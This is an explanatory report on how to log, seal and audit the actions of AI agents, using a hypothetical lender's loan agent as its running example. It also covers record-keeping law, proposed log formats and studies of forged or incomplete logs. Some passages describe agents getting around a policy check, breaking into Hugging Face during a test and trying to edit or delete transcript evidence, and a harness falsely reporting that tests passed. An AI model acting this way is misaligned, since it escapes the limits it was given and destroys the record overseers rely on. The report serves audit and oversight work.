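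The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026) explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on how an agency uses it, for example whether officials relied on it in a decision, circulated it to colleagues or added it to an agency system. The same prompt could therefore be a record in one office and a personal note in another.

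The National Archives gives examples of what counts as a record. Prompts that an agency saves in its own system and uses for official business would likely be records, and so would an audit trail that it captures and uses in an investigation. An audit trail that an employee switches on only as a memory aid, and that nobody else uses, is probably a personal file. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that stays on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude, unless someone downloads or otherwise captures it for official use.

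These tests work less well for agents. The guidance lists five common uses of AI, such as answering research questions and drafting documents, and in all five a person asks for an output and then decides what to do with it. An agent that approves benefit claims may complete thousands of cases before anyone opens its log. The log becomes valuable when a claimant appeals, but an agency that treated it as a non-record could have deleted it by then.

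An agency would have trouble defending that deletion. Under the guidance, agencies' record policies must protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by government decisions, and material that an agency relied on in a decision is likely to be a record. The agent's queries and tool results would seem to qualify as records if they determined whether someone received a benefit. But the agency might be able to discard some of them early, because the National Archives allows agencies to destroy certain intermediary records once the later record exists.

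By contrast, the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats AI-generated content that a government agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record, which the agency must manage as such. Australian officials therefore don't first have to decide whether an agent's reply is a record. Retention requirements vary with the content's purpose and value.

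### California's rules on AI data and internal use

California has removed much of this uncertainty for employers. Since October 2025, its employment discrimination regulations have required them to keep "automated-decision system data", which includes such a system's inputs and outputs, for at least four years. If an agent screens job applicants, the employer therefore has to keep the CVs the agent assessed and the scores it gave, whether or not they count as communications or final records. The regulations do not require tamper evidence or expressly require employers to keep every tool call.

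Another California law, SB 53, was passed in 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. As passed, it does not require them to log what their internal agents do, so state officials may have no log against which to check a developer's conclusions.

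## What a record of an agent's action contains

A log can settle a dispute only if it records the facts in dispute. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between actions that a log covers and actions that an auditor can reconstruct from it. If the lender's log shows that the agent queried the credit bureau but omits the query and the reply, it covers the action, but an auditor cannot use it to reconstruct what the agent asked or which score it received.

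The table below shows one complete record, in which the hypothetical lender's agent emails a letter to an applicant whose loan it has refused. The table includes only the first and last characters of each hash.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record and run | rec-88213, in run-4471 for application A-20931 | Which action, in which case? |
| Agent | loan-agent-03 | Which agent acted? |
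| Versions | Model: example-model-2026-02-10. Harness: 4.2.0. Instructions: version 17 | What was the agent running on? |
| Acting for | The lender's consumer credit department | For whom? |
| Permission | Grant g-5102: send decision letters to the address in the application, until 18:00 | Under which permission? |
| Tool | Mail service, "send email" | Which tool? |
| Arguments | To: j.moreau@example.com. Subject: Your loan application. Body: SHA-256 b07e…91. Attachment: decision.pdf, SHA-256 3fa9…c2 | What exactly did the agent ask the tool to do? |
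| Result | Accepted for delivery as message m-77120 | What came back? |
| Times | Call: 12 March 2026, 10:44:07.120 UTC. Reply: 10:44:07.910. Record written: 10:44:07.934 | When? |
| Caused by | rec-88212, the decision to refuse | Which earlier step led to this? |
| Writer and seal | Harness, with the previous record's hash and a signature | Who wrote the record, and has anyone changed it? |

### How an auditor would use the fields

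The version entries help explain changes in the agent's behaviour. If refusals jump on 3 March, the lender can check whether that day it installed a new harness, edited the instructions or started using a new model. If the record gave only a name such as "loan agent", the lender could not tell these causes apart.

The permission entry refers to a grant, a permission that an authorization server issues and records. The grant number lets an auditor look up what the agent was allowed to do at 10:44 and who had approved it. A click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window is weaker evidence. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) does not count such a click as authorization unless the software ties it to a grant.

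The result "accepted for delivery" means only that the mail service took the message, and the applicant may never have received it. The message number lets an auditor find the same email in the mail service's own log.

Recording when the agent acted separately from when the record was written helps to expose late entries. If the agent sent the email at 10:44 and the harness wrote the record at 16:30, someone should ask why the record was late.

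An auditor can follow the "caused by" entry back to the decision, and from there to the bureau's score and the applicant's payslips. The entry also gives context that a list of completed actions lacks. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and then gets a person's approval for the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

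### If the recipient or the attachment's hash is missing

Suppose the lender has a rule that decisions may go only to the address in the application. If its records have no recipient field, an auditor cannot check the rule for any email, no matter how many emails are logged. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, the log cannot show whether the agent complied.

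Without the missing field, the auditor also couldn't resolve a complaint that the letter never arrived. The agent may have used an old address, sent the letter to another customer, or sent it correctly to a mailbox that filtered it out. Sending it to another customer would disclose personal financial data. The mail service's log might contain the address, but the auditor would need the message number to look it up reliably.

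If the record lacks a hash of the attachment, an auditor can't tell from it which file the agent sent. The record would show that the agent sent "decision.pdf" to the right person, but every letter that day may have had the same file name, so the agent could have attached another applicant's letter. Or the applicant might produce a letter that gives low income as the reason for refusal, while the copy in the lender's files gives missed payments. With the recorded hash, an auditor can hash both copies and see which one the agent sent.

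In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) works through a similar case with constructed records. Before a firm's agent emails a document outside the firm, policy requires a person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, the agent's log, the authorization server and the mail gateway all recorded the same recipient and hash, so the email complied. The agent sent another email to a press address after a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorization server held no grant for it. If that server's log was complete, the second email broke the policy.

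A third email in Zhao's case has no grant number or identifier linking it to other logs, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao classes the email as undecidable, because a permission missing from the surviving records may still have existed. An auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure and not accuse the agent of sending the email without approval.

### Three proposed formats

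Several people have proposed standard fields in internet drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires after six months unless a new one replaces it. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a single-author draft, adapts an IETF framework for registering signed statements with an independent service. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), also by a single author, proposes a general log format for agents.

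The draft with the most institutional support is *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), whose authors include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It began as the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group on software identity adopted and renamed in September 2026, according to that draft's status page. AIMS is mainly about how agents log in and obtain permission, so it lists seven minimum audit fields but does not define a full record format.

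| Question | Emirdag | Sharif | AIMS minimum fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent and model? | Agent, model and framework versions | Agent and its software version; model optional | Agent only |
| For whom? | Operator; the person or body it acts for is optional | No field | User or system, if the agent acts for one |
| Under which permission? | Optional | Login method optional; no field for the grant | Authorization decision |
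| Which tool and arguments? | Tool, and a hash of the input | Tool, and a hash of the arguments | Tool and action, without arguments |
| What came back? | Outcome, and a hash of the output | Outcome, and a hash of the reply | No field |
| When? | Time of the action and time of capture | Time, and whether the record came before, during or after the action | Time |
| Which earlier step? | Optional | Previous record in the session | An identifier that links related events |

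The remaining AIMS fields cover any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and later events such as withdrawing the agent's access.

None of the three would guarantee a record as complete as the lender's. AIMS covers permission well, but a log that met only its minimum could omit both the recipient and the attachment's hash. Zhao points out the missing arguments and suggests adding them. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a signed "Permit" that commits to the exact bytes of the request, including the recipient and any attachment the request contains.

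Sharif's parent field can mislead because it identifies the immediately preceding record, which may be unrelated to the cause. If the harness logs a routine key change between the decision to send an email and the email itself, the email's record lists the key change as its parent. Emirdag's parent field is meant to show causes, but operators may leave it empty.

The drafts also differ on which actions need a record. Emirdag requires exactly one record, called an AgentInteractionRecord, for each "material action". An action is material if it does at least one of the following:

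- transfers money or financial instruments, or authorises a transfer;
- creates, changes or ends a legal obligation;
- accesses, changes or transmits data that the law protects;
- produces a decision that materially affects someone's rights or interests;
- commits an outside system to something that is hard to undo.

A refused loan clearly meets the fourth test, and Emirdag lists credit decisions as a type of material action. Reading the applicant's file, querying the bureau and sending the payslips to a hosted model all involve personal data, so they would meet the third. The tests would therefore exclude very little for this lender. They would exclude more for an agent that mostly edits code, and could leave out useful evidence, such as an attempted change that a policy check stopped before it had any outside effect.

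Sharif requires a record type for each kind of event, including tool calls, replies, decisions and errors. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, any action that changes something outside the agent also needs a record before it happens and another afterwards. A record written only after an email was sent could not show that the harness had checked the permission before sending it. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions in advance and writing tamper-evident records, so the extra step need not be slow.

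None of these drafts creates a legal duty. "MUST" in an internet draft applies to software that claims to follow the draft, so the lender would be bound only if it promised a customer or supplier to comply. A working group has adopted AIMS, but that does not make it a standard. The April version of Emirdag's draft expired on 15 October 2026. Sharif aims for the IETF's standards track, but the IETF's page listed the March version as an individual draft. The August version still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, although the EU has postponed them.

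There are other competing proposals, including *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), another format with a single author. The IETF does not yet have a group dedicated to the subject. In July 2026 it declined a request for a session on auditing agents, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). A lender that chooses a format now will probably have to change it later, so capturing the right facts matters more than adopting one draft's field names.

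### Full text or only a hash

The agent's prompts and tool results contain payslips, addresses and credit histories. Copying them into every record would expose that data to everyone who can read the log. Sharif therefore forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and requires hashes instead. Emirdag also requires hashes but allows a readable summary.

An auditor can use a hash to check whether a copy of a text is exact, but cannot recover the text from the hash. If the lender keeps only the hash of the bureau's report, the auditor must get an exact copy from somewhere else. A report reissued by the bureau may not match, because a new print date would change the hash even if the score were still 640.

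Hashes also protect short, predictable values poorly. Credit scores from 300 to 850 have only 551 possible values, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. Sharif states that nobody can reverse the hash of an action's full content, which is reasonable for a long document but not for a score hashed alone. Under Emirdag's draft, a score could be hashed alone when an operator redacts it from a record. Mixing a secret random value into the score before hashing would prevent this guessing, but an auditor would need that value to check the score later.

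The best arrangement for the lender is probably to put hashes in the log and keep the exact documents in a separate store that fewer people can open. Sharif allows this if the record number links the two. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, also prefer hashes for tool results, and suggest encrypting any full text in a record so that only a particular auditor can read it.

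The recipient's address is a reasonable exception, which is why the lender's record contains it in full. Sharif's format would hash all the arguments of the call together, so an auditor who suspected a wrong address would need the exact text of the entire call to check.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Emirdag and Sharif both treat a hash of this text as optional, and neither requires the text itself. The operator may not have the full text, because some hosted models return only a summary.

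Suppose the agent's reasoning gives the applicant's debt payments as 48% of income, above the lender's limit of 45%. An auditor can check that figure against the payslips and the bureau's report. If the correct figure is 38%, the auditor has found a likely error that might have taken hours to find without the reasoning.

If the figure is correct, the record shows that the model produced this explanation before it refused the loan, but not that the explanation caused the refusal, because the model generates its reasoning as text, just as it generates the email. The applicant's postcode could have influenced the decision without appearing in the reasoning. To investigate that, the lender would have to run many pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the decisions.

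There is a good case for keeping the reasoning behind each refusal in the restricted store with the other documents. Its hash alone would be of little use, because the hash could confirm that a text produced later was the original, but if the lender had deleted the text, there would be nothing to compare it with.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Linking records gets harder when one agent passes work to another. Nian and colleagues give an example in which agent A asks agent B to do a task, and B calls an outside service to complete it. If the log contains only B's call, an auditor can see that B made the call but not that A started the task. The same problem would arise if the lender had a separate agent run its credit queries.

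Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that every record carry two identifiers, one shared across the entire task and one pointing to the event that led to the recorded event. When one agent delegates to another, a separate record would name both agents, the permission passed on and when it expires. In their sample, one agent gives another permission to send email for about half an hour. An auditor could then check whether the second agent stayed within that permission and whether the first had the authority to give it.

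The other formats handle this less completely. Emirdag keeps a separate sequence of records for each agent, and its fields for the parent record and the chain of authority are optional. Sharif requires a record of each delegation. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path gets its own session and the delegation record must refer to that session, but the draft's list of delegation fields doesn't include one for the session number.

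When agents repeatedly pass on authority between companies, existing access tokens do not adequately express or verify that authority, according to *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026). For example, a bureau that received a query from the lender's second agent might be able to verify that agent but not the chain of permission behind it.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that shared identifiers can also reveal who took part in a task, roughly how large it was and how its steps fitted together. The bureau could learn, for example, that three queries belonged to one application. The lender could avoid this by sending the bureau an opaque code and keeping the key to it, but an auditor would then need the lender's help to connect the two companies' records.

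## How a log is made tamper-evident

The lender's record of the refusal letter ends with two protections, the previous record's hash and a signature. The lender controls both the log and the signing key, so neither protection would expose the lender's own changes unless an outsider already held a fingerprint of the log.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. Emirdag's draft computes it like this:

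`chain_hash = SHA-256(content_hash || prev_chain_hash || timestamp || agent_id)`

The double bars mean that the program joins the four values end to end before hashing them. The content hash is the fingerprint of the record, and the previous chain hash comes from the preceding entry (the first entry uses 32 zero bytes instead). The chain hash also covers the timestamp and the agent's identifier, so an auditor can check who acted, when and in what order without reading the records.

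The draft specifies the exact byte layout, so the input for an agent called loan-agent-03 is always 89 bytes long. Two programs that write the same record differently will get different hashes. If one writes a loan amount as 5000 and the other as 5000.0, an honest record will appear to have been altered. Emirdag therefore requires a standardised form of JSON, a common text format for data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a prototype log for agents, uses a binary format to avoid the same problem.

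The table shows a log with three entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Content hash | Previous chain hash | Chain hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bureau returns a score of 640 | c1a4 | 0000 | 7e20 |
| 2 | Agent refuses the loan | 58d3 | 7e20 | b94f |
| 3 | Agent emails the letter | e60b | b94f | 2c87 |

An employee now changes 640 to 540 in entry 1 and tries to hide it:

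1. If the employee changes only the score, the record's fingerprint becomes 93f5, but the log still lists c1a4.
2. If the employee corrects the content hash as well, the formula gives a chain hash of 41ad, but the log still lists 7e20.
3. If the employee corrects that too, entry 2 still gives 7e20 as the previous chain hash, so the two entries no longer fit together.

The employee therefore has to recompute entries 2 and 3 as well. Every link then matches again, and the only trace is that the last chain hash has changed from 2c87 to, say, 6f3e. Nobody will notice unless they know it used to be 2c87.

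### Rewriting the chain or cutting it short

Recomputing a long chain takes little time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small logging library that checked a chain of 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds on one processor core. The lender's agent produces about 1.83 million entries in six months (183 days at 10,000 a day). At the speeds Nakrani measured, checking them all would take about 22 seconds, and rebuilding the chain after an edit would take little more than a minute. Nakrani acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could edit an entry and rebuild the chain.

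Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the employee deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still match, so nothing needs to be recomputed. Numbering the entries reveals a deletion from the middle of the log but not one from the end.

AI agents, as well as employees, may have access to the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an independent investigation that documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. An agent that can write to its own log could recompute a hash chain as easily as an employee could.

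### Who holds the signing key

Under Emirdag's draft, the operator signs every record, and the signature covers the chain hash. To hide the edited score, the employee would need new signatures for all three entries, so access to the log files would no longer be enough. For each record, an auditor checks the content hash, the chain hash, the signature, and whether the sequence number is one higher than the previous record's.

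This works only if the people who can edit the log cannot use the key. The draft requires operators to keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, or in something equally tamper-resistant. They must also replace the key at least once a year and record each replacement in the chain, so auditors know which key to use for which records.

However, the module signs whatever an authorised program sends it. An intruder who takes over the harness could get it to sign false entries without seeing the key. The lender owns the module and could have it sign an entire rewritten log. Signatures don't reveal truncation either, because those on the remaining entries stay valid.

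### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who steals an ordinary signing key can forge old entries as well as new ones. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to protect everything written before the break-in. An earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the method in detail:

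1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key.
2. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code over the latest hash in the chain. The code works like a signature, except that the same key both makes and checks it.
3. The logging machine hashes the key to get the next one and permanently erases the old one.

Because a hash can't be reversed, an intruder who arrives after entry 5,000 finds the key for entry 5,001 but can't work out the earlier ones. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log. When a log closes normally, the logging machine writes a final entry and erases the last key. An intruder who arrives later can't cut off the end and write a new closing entry, so the trusted machine can detect the truncation.

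Schneier and Kelsey point out that once an attacker controls the machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants, and no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. The scheme also assumes that the machine erases its old keys, but a lender that has run the machine from the start could secretly keep copies of them all. Evolving keys therefore give an applicant no protection against the lender, although they do protect the lender against a later intruder.

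Small design mistakes can also undo the protection. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its authentication codes unencrypted beside the log, so an attacker could delete the most recent entries and put back an older code that matched the remaining entries. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the codes it stores.

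### Checkpoints lodged with another party

A checkpoint is a fingerprint of the whole log at one moment, stored with another party. In a hash chain, the latest chain hash can serve as the checkpoint because it depends on every earlier entry. If the lender had sent 2c87 to an outside auditor on the evening of the refusal, the rewritten log, which ends in 6f3e, would not match it in June. A log with the third entry cut off would not match it either. The auditor could hold the checkpoint without learning anything about the applicant.

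A checkpoint does not protect entries written after it. If the lender sends one every midnight, an employee has more than thirteen hours to change a score recorded at 10:42. With hourly checkpoints, at most about 400 of the lender's entries would be exposed at any one time on an average day.

Emirdag's draft narrows the gap further by having the operator submit each record to an independent evidence custodian, which checks that the record continues the chain and returns a signed receipt. The custodian must reject any record that the operator captured more than 300 seconds before submitting it. But the operator supplies the capture time, so this rule would not stop a lender from submitting an old record with a false time.

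The custodian has to be independent of the operator. According to Emirdag, the tamper-evidence guarantees are void if one organisation plays both roles, and an operator and a custodian who collude could fabricate or suppress records. Even an honest custodian can protect only the records it receives. Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints cannot reveal an action that the operator left out of the log.

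### Trusted timestamps and blockchains

A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time. The lender could send it the latest chain hash each night and keep the signed reply. Brömme explains that such a timestamp shows that the data existed by that time, but not exactly when the event took place.

A timestamp also doesn't show that there was only one log. On the day of the refusal, the lender could have two versions timestamped, one with a score of 640 and the other with 540. In June it could present whichever suited it. Engineers call this a fork, and a hash chain can't reveal it because each version is internally consistent.

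Publishing the checkpoints makes a fork harder to hide. Agent Flight Recorder groups entries into numbered batches and writes a 32-byte fingerprint of each batch to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The first fingerprint published for a batch counts, and a conflicting one published later is evidence of misconduct. The auditor needs to know in advance which identity the operator publishes under, because otherwise the operator could keep a second log under another name.

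Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 checkpoints on a test network and estimated prices from it. With a checkpoint every 100 entries, the checkpoints for the lender's six months would cost about $126,000 on the main Ethereum blockchain and about $42 on a network built on top of it. One checkpoint a day would reduce the six-month total on Ethereum to about $1,260. These estimates assume fixed network fees and a price of $2,500 for one ether, Ethereum's currency, but the fees and the price change constantly.

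According to the paper, a public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, but a timestamping authority or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler when they have already agreed on an auditor. The first case could arise when one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and something goes wrong. The lender is closer to the second case, because its regulator or auditor can say whose checkpoints it will accept. A daily checkpoint in the auditor's own files would expose an edit made weeks later just as well as a blockchain would.

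### Write-once storage

The write-once storage that US brokerages once had to use prevents deletion, at least for a set period, rather than only revealing it. In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey suggested writable CDs or even a paper printout. Cloud companies now sell storage with an "object lock" that serves the same purpose. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, suggests this kind of storage for the latest hash of its audit chain.

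The owner still decides what goes into the storage. If the employee changes the score from 640 to 540 before the harness uploads the entry, the storage will preserve the altered score. Signing each entry as soon as it is created protects it until it is uploaded, so Zhao and colleagues suggest combining signatures with non-rewritable storage.

The lender could also write an altered log to a second write-once store and show the auditor only that one. An outside checkpoint would reveal the switch because it would match only the original log. But if the lender lost the original, the checkpoint would prove only that a log had existed, because the log's contents can't be recovered from it. A lender that wants its log to be useful in a dispute therefore needs both write-once storage and an outside checkpoint.

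### Merkle trees

Hash chains are awkward when an auditor needs only one entry. To prove that a bureau reply from March is part of the log covered by a checkpoint in September, the lender would have to supply all the links in between, about 1.8 million of them. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. For a log with eight entries, it works like this:

1. The program hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
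2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root.

The root serves as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the lender supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the root. This method, called an inclusion proof, doesn't disclose the other seven entries, which may concern other applicants.

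The proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size. Twenty levels of pairing can cover 1,048,576 entries, so the lender's 1.83 million entries need 21 levels, which can cover 2,097,152. A proof for any entry in the six months needs at most 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the entries of an earlier one. Suppose the auditor holds the root from when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The lender supplies the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the old root together with this hash and should get the new root. If the lender has altered any of the first four entries, the lender will not find a hash that produces the new root.

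Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, developed a tree of this kind for logs kept by someone the auditors don't trust. The log's keeper must be able to prove that individual entries are still present and that the log is consistent with what others saw earlier. They reported that it could handle more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second on the computers of the time.

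The best-known use of Merkle trees in logging is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains that anyone can audit the logs and notice a suspect certificate. The eventual aim is for browsers to refuse certificates that are not in a log. An earlier draft of the same title (IETF, 2021) notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

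A lending log would lack some of the checks that make this system work. Website owners have a reason to watch the public logs for false certificates in their name, and browser makers can reject unlogged certificates. An applicant cannot browse a lender's private log, so the tree gives no more protection than an ordinary file unless an auditor keeps the old roots, asks for proofs and checks them.

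Inclusion proofs also cannot show that an entry is absent from the log. The lender can prove that the log contains a particular bureau query, but not that it contains no second query about the same applicant. To check that, the auditor would have to read all 1.83 million entries. In its design for verifiable logs, Google calls a check that requires the complete data a "full audit" and expects only a small number of dedicated auditors to carry one out.

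### What the prototypes cost to run

Several recent prototypes combine these techniques for AI systems. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes one that turns each event into a fixed number of hashes and signs them. Every record is the same size, so an outsider can't guess from its length whether it concerns a medical scan or a short note. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which uses a Merkle tree to record agents' actions on a personal computer.

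| Prototype | Protection | Test computer | Time per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | Hash chain | One core of a 2.8 GHz server | 22 microseconds |
| Constant-size evidence (Kao) | Hashed fields and a signature | 16-core, 3.0 GHz server | 28 microseconds on one core |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain | Apple M-series computer, 16 GB of memory | 48 microseconds (median) |
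| PunkGo (Zhang) | Merkle tree | Intel Core i7-14700K, 64 GB of memory | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds (median) |

These times can't be used to rank the systems because the tests measured different things. Zhang's times include checking permissions and saving each action to a database, and storage accounts for most of the delay. Nakrani's test compared the hash chain with adding plain entries to a list in memory, which took 0.24 microseconds per entry. Most of the tests used artificial workloads, but Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 actions in total, and found that full protection added about 14 microseconds per action.

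The lender's agent takes one action every 8.6 seconds on average. PunkGo, the slowest of the four, handled about 400 actions a second, so it could record a day of the lender's actions in 25 seconds. Agent Flight Recorder used 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 for a plain log. At 512 bytes each, six months of entries would take up slightly less than a gigabyte, not counting any full documents the lender keeps elsewhere.

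Some entries take longer than the average. In Agent Flight Recorder, one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the program had to prepare a blockchain transaction. That delay would hardly affect an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply.

PunkGo has a more serious problem with long logs. Its proofs stayed small, at 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, but producing one took 19 milliseconds because the program loaded every hash in the log first. Zhang found it impractical to test 100,000 entries. The lender would reach that number in ten days, so it could not use this version of PunkGo for a six-month log. Zhang expects loading only the necessary hashes to solve the problem.

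Speed matters more for logs that record every request a program makes to the operating system, which can number many thousands a second. In stress tests by Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries, while Nitro lost almost none. A lender that also logged its servers at this level would need to check for such losses, because even perfect signatures are of little use when most events are missing from the log.

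### What the attack tests found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two, and checked which layers of protection revealed the change.

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With a blockchain as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
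| Create a second version (fork) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes only to the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. The Merkle tree caught those changes because the program had already stored a fingerprint of the entry when it sealed the batch. Only the comparison with the published fingerprints revealed the forks.

AuditWeave detected the tampering in all 2,000 of Nakrani's random trials of edits, deletions, insertions and swaps. Zhang altered one of five entries directly in PunkGo's database, and that entry's inclusion proof then failed. A separate program written to check PunkGo's proofs also confirmed all ten genuine ones.

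Detection follows from the mathematics, so these results mainly show that the programmers implemented it correctly, as Nakrani says of AuditWeave. The simulated attackers also changed entries without rebuilding the hashes that followed. A competent insider would rebuild those hashes and any Merkle tree kept on the same machine, and then only a fingerprint held elsewhere would reveal the change. Zhang explicitly excludes attackers with administrator access to the computer, which the lender's own administrators have.

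### When many agents write at once

In a hash chain, the program can't finish one entry until it has the hash of the previous one. If ten agents act at the same moment, their entries must either wait in a queue or go into separate chains.

*aiAuthZ* and PunkGo use a single ordered log. Agent Flight Recorder does too, but it marks entries from tool calls that ran at the same time, so that an auditor doesn't assume they happened in the order the program recorded them. In Emirdag's draft, each agent has its own chain, so agents don't have to wait for each other. If one agent does several things at once, its entries queue in order of arrival.

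Other designs divide the work among processor cores. Nitro gives each core its own signing key and authentication code. Kao's program signs entries independently and links them afterwards, which let it process 280,000 entries a second on 16 cores, compared with 35,000 on one.

Separate chains make it harder to establish what happened first. Suppose one agent obtains a loan officer's approval and another sends the letter. Each chain shows the order of its own agent's actions, but to check whether the approval came before the letter, an auditor has to compare timestamps from two computers, whose clocks may disagree. Checkpoints on a blockchain don't resolve this because, as Brömme points out, their order can depend on fees, batching and network delays. Brömme recommends a central controller that numbers events as they arrive.

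Schneier and Kelsey suggested another approach, in which machines exchange their latest chain hashes and record them in each other's logs. If the approving agent sends its latest hash along with the approval, and the second agent records that hash before it sends the letter, the second chain shows that the approval came first. Anyone rewriting the approval later would have to rewrite both chains.

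Separate chains also make it easier to lose an agent's entire history, because the other chains remain intact if one disappears. A lender that uses separate chains should therefore list every agent's latest chain hash in each checkpoint, including agents that did nothing that day. For the hypothetical lender, a single queue is simpler. Even if its agents became a thousand times as busy, they would average about 116 entries a second, less than a third of what PunkGo could handle.

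## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

A log's hashes will all match even if the harness skipped one of the credit bureau's replies or recorded an email that the agent never sent.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, an open-source coding agent, which they modified so that the harness falsified its own record during the run. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph that the model had never written, with the claim that the agent had rerun the tests and all of them had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

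### Sixteen frameworks and 37 missing tool calls

All sixteen agent frameworks that the same study audited, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, rely on the harness to keep the record, so an outsider cannot check the record without trusting the harness. Only three had any kind of lasting audit log. In fourteen, the harness either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal use.

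An AI model made these judgments, and a model from a second vendor also found no framework with a checkable record. The human reviewers checked only verdicts on other features. They agreed with the first model on 26 of 33, slightly below the researchers' 80% threshold.

A log can also lose entries without anyone trying to falsify it. In 28 ordinary runs of SWE-agent, another coding agent, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. The harness had rejected 35 of them, either because the model had made several calls at once or because a call contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. It sent each rejection to the model but saved neither the call nor the rejection. The researchers could not explain the other two missing calls.

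SWE-agent did not carry out the rejected calls, so their absence may matter little in a coding task. It would matter more at the lender, where an attempt to email an applicant's letter to the wrong address is worth investigating even if the harness blocked it.

### How often readers notice a false record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record without any technical check. They made altered copies of 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing a message, and mixed these with the unaltered originals. They then asked three AI models and twenty people to judge whether someone had altered each record.

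| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three per record) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many records overall. If an auditor used it on 1,000 records, ten of them false, it would flag eight or nine of the false records and about 410 genuine ones.

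The models were much better at working out what had gone wrong in a run, and correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs using the harness's record. But they described 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as corroborated by something other than the agent's own words, when only 41% to 69% were under the researchers' fixed rules. An auditor who uses a model to review the lender's log could therefore get a sensible explanation of a refusal, presented with too much confidence.

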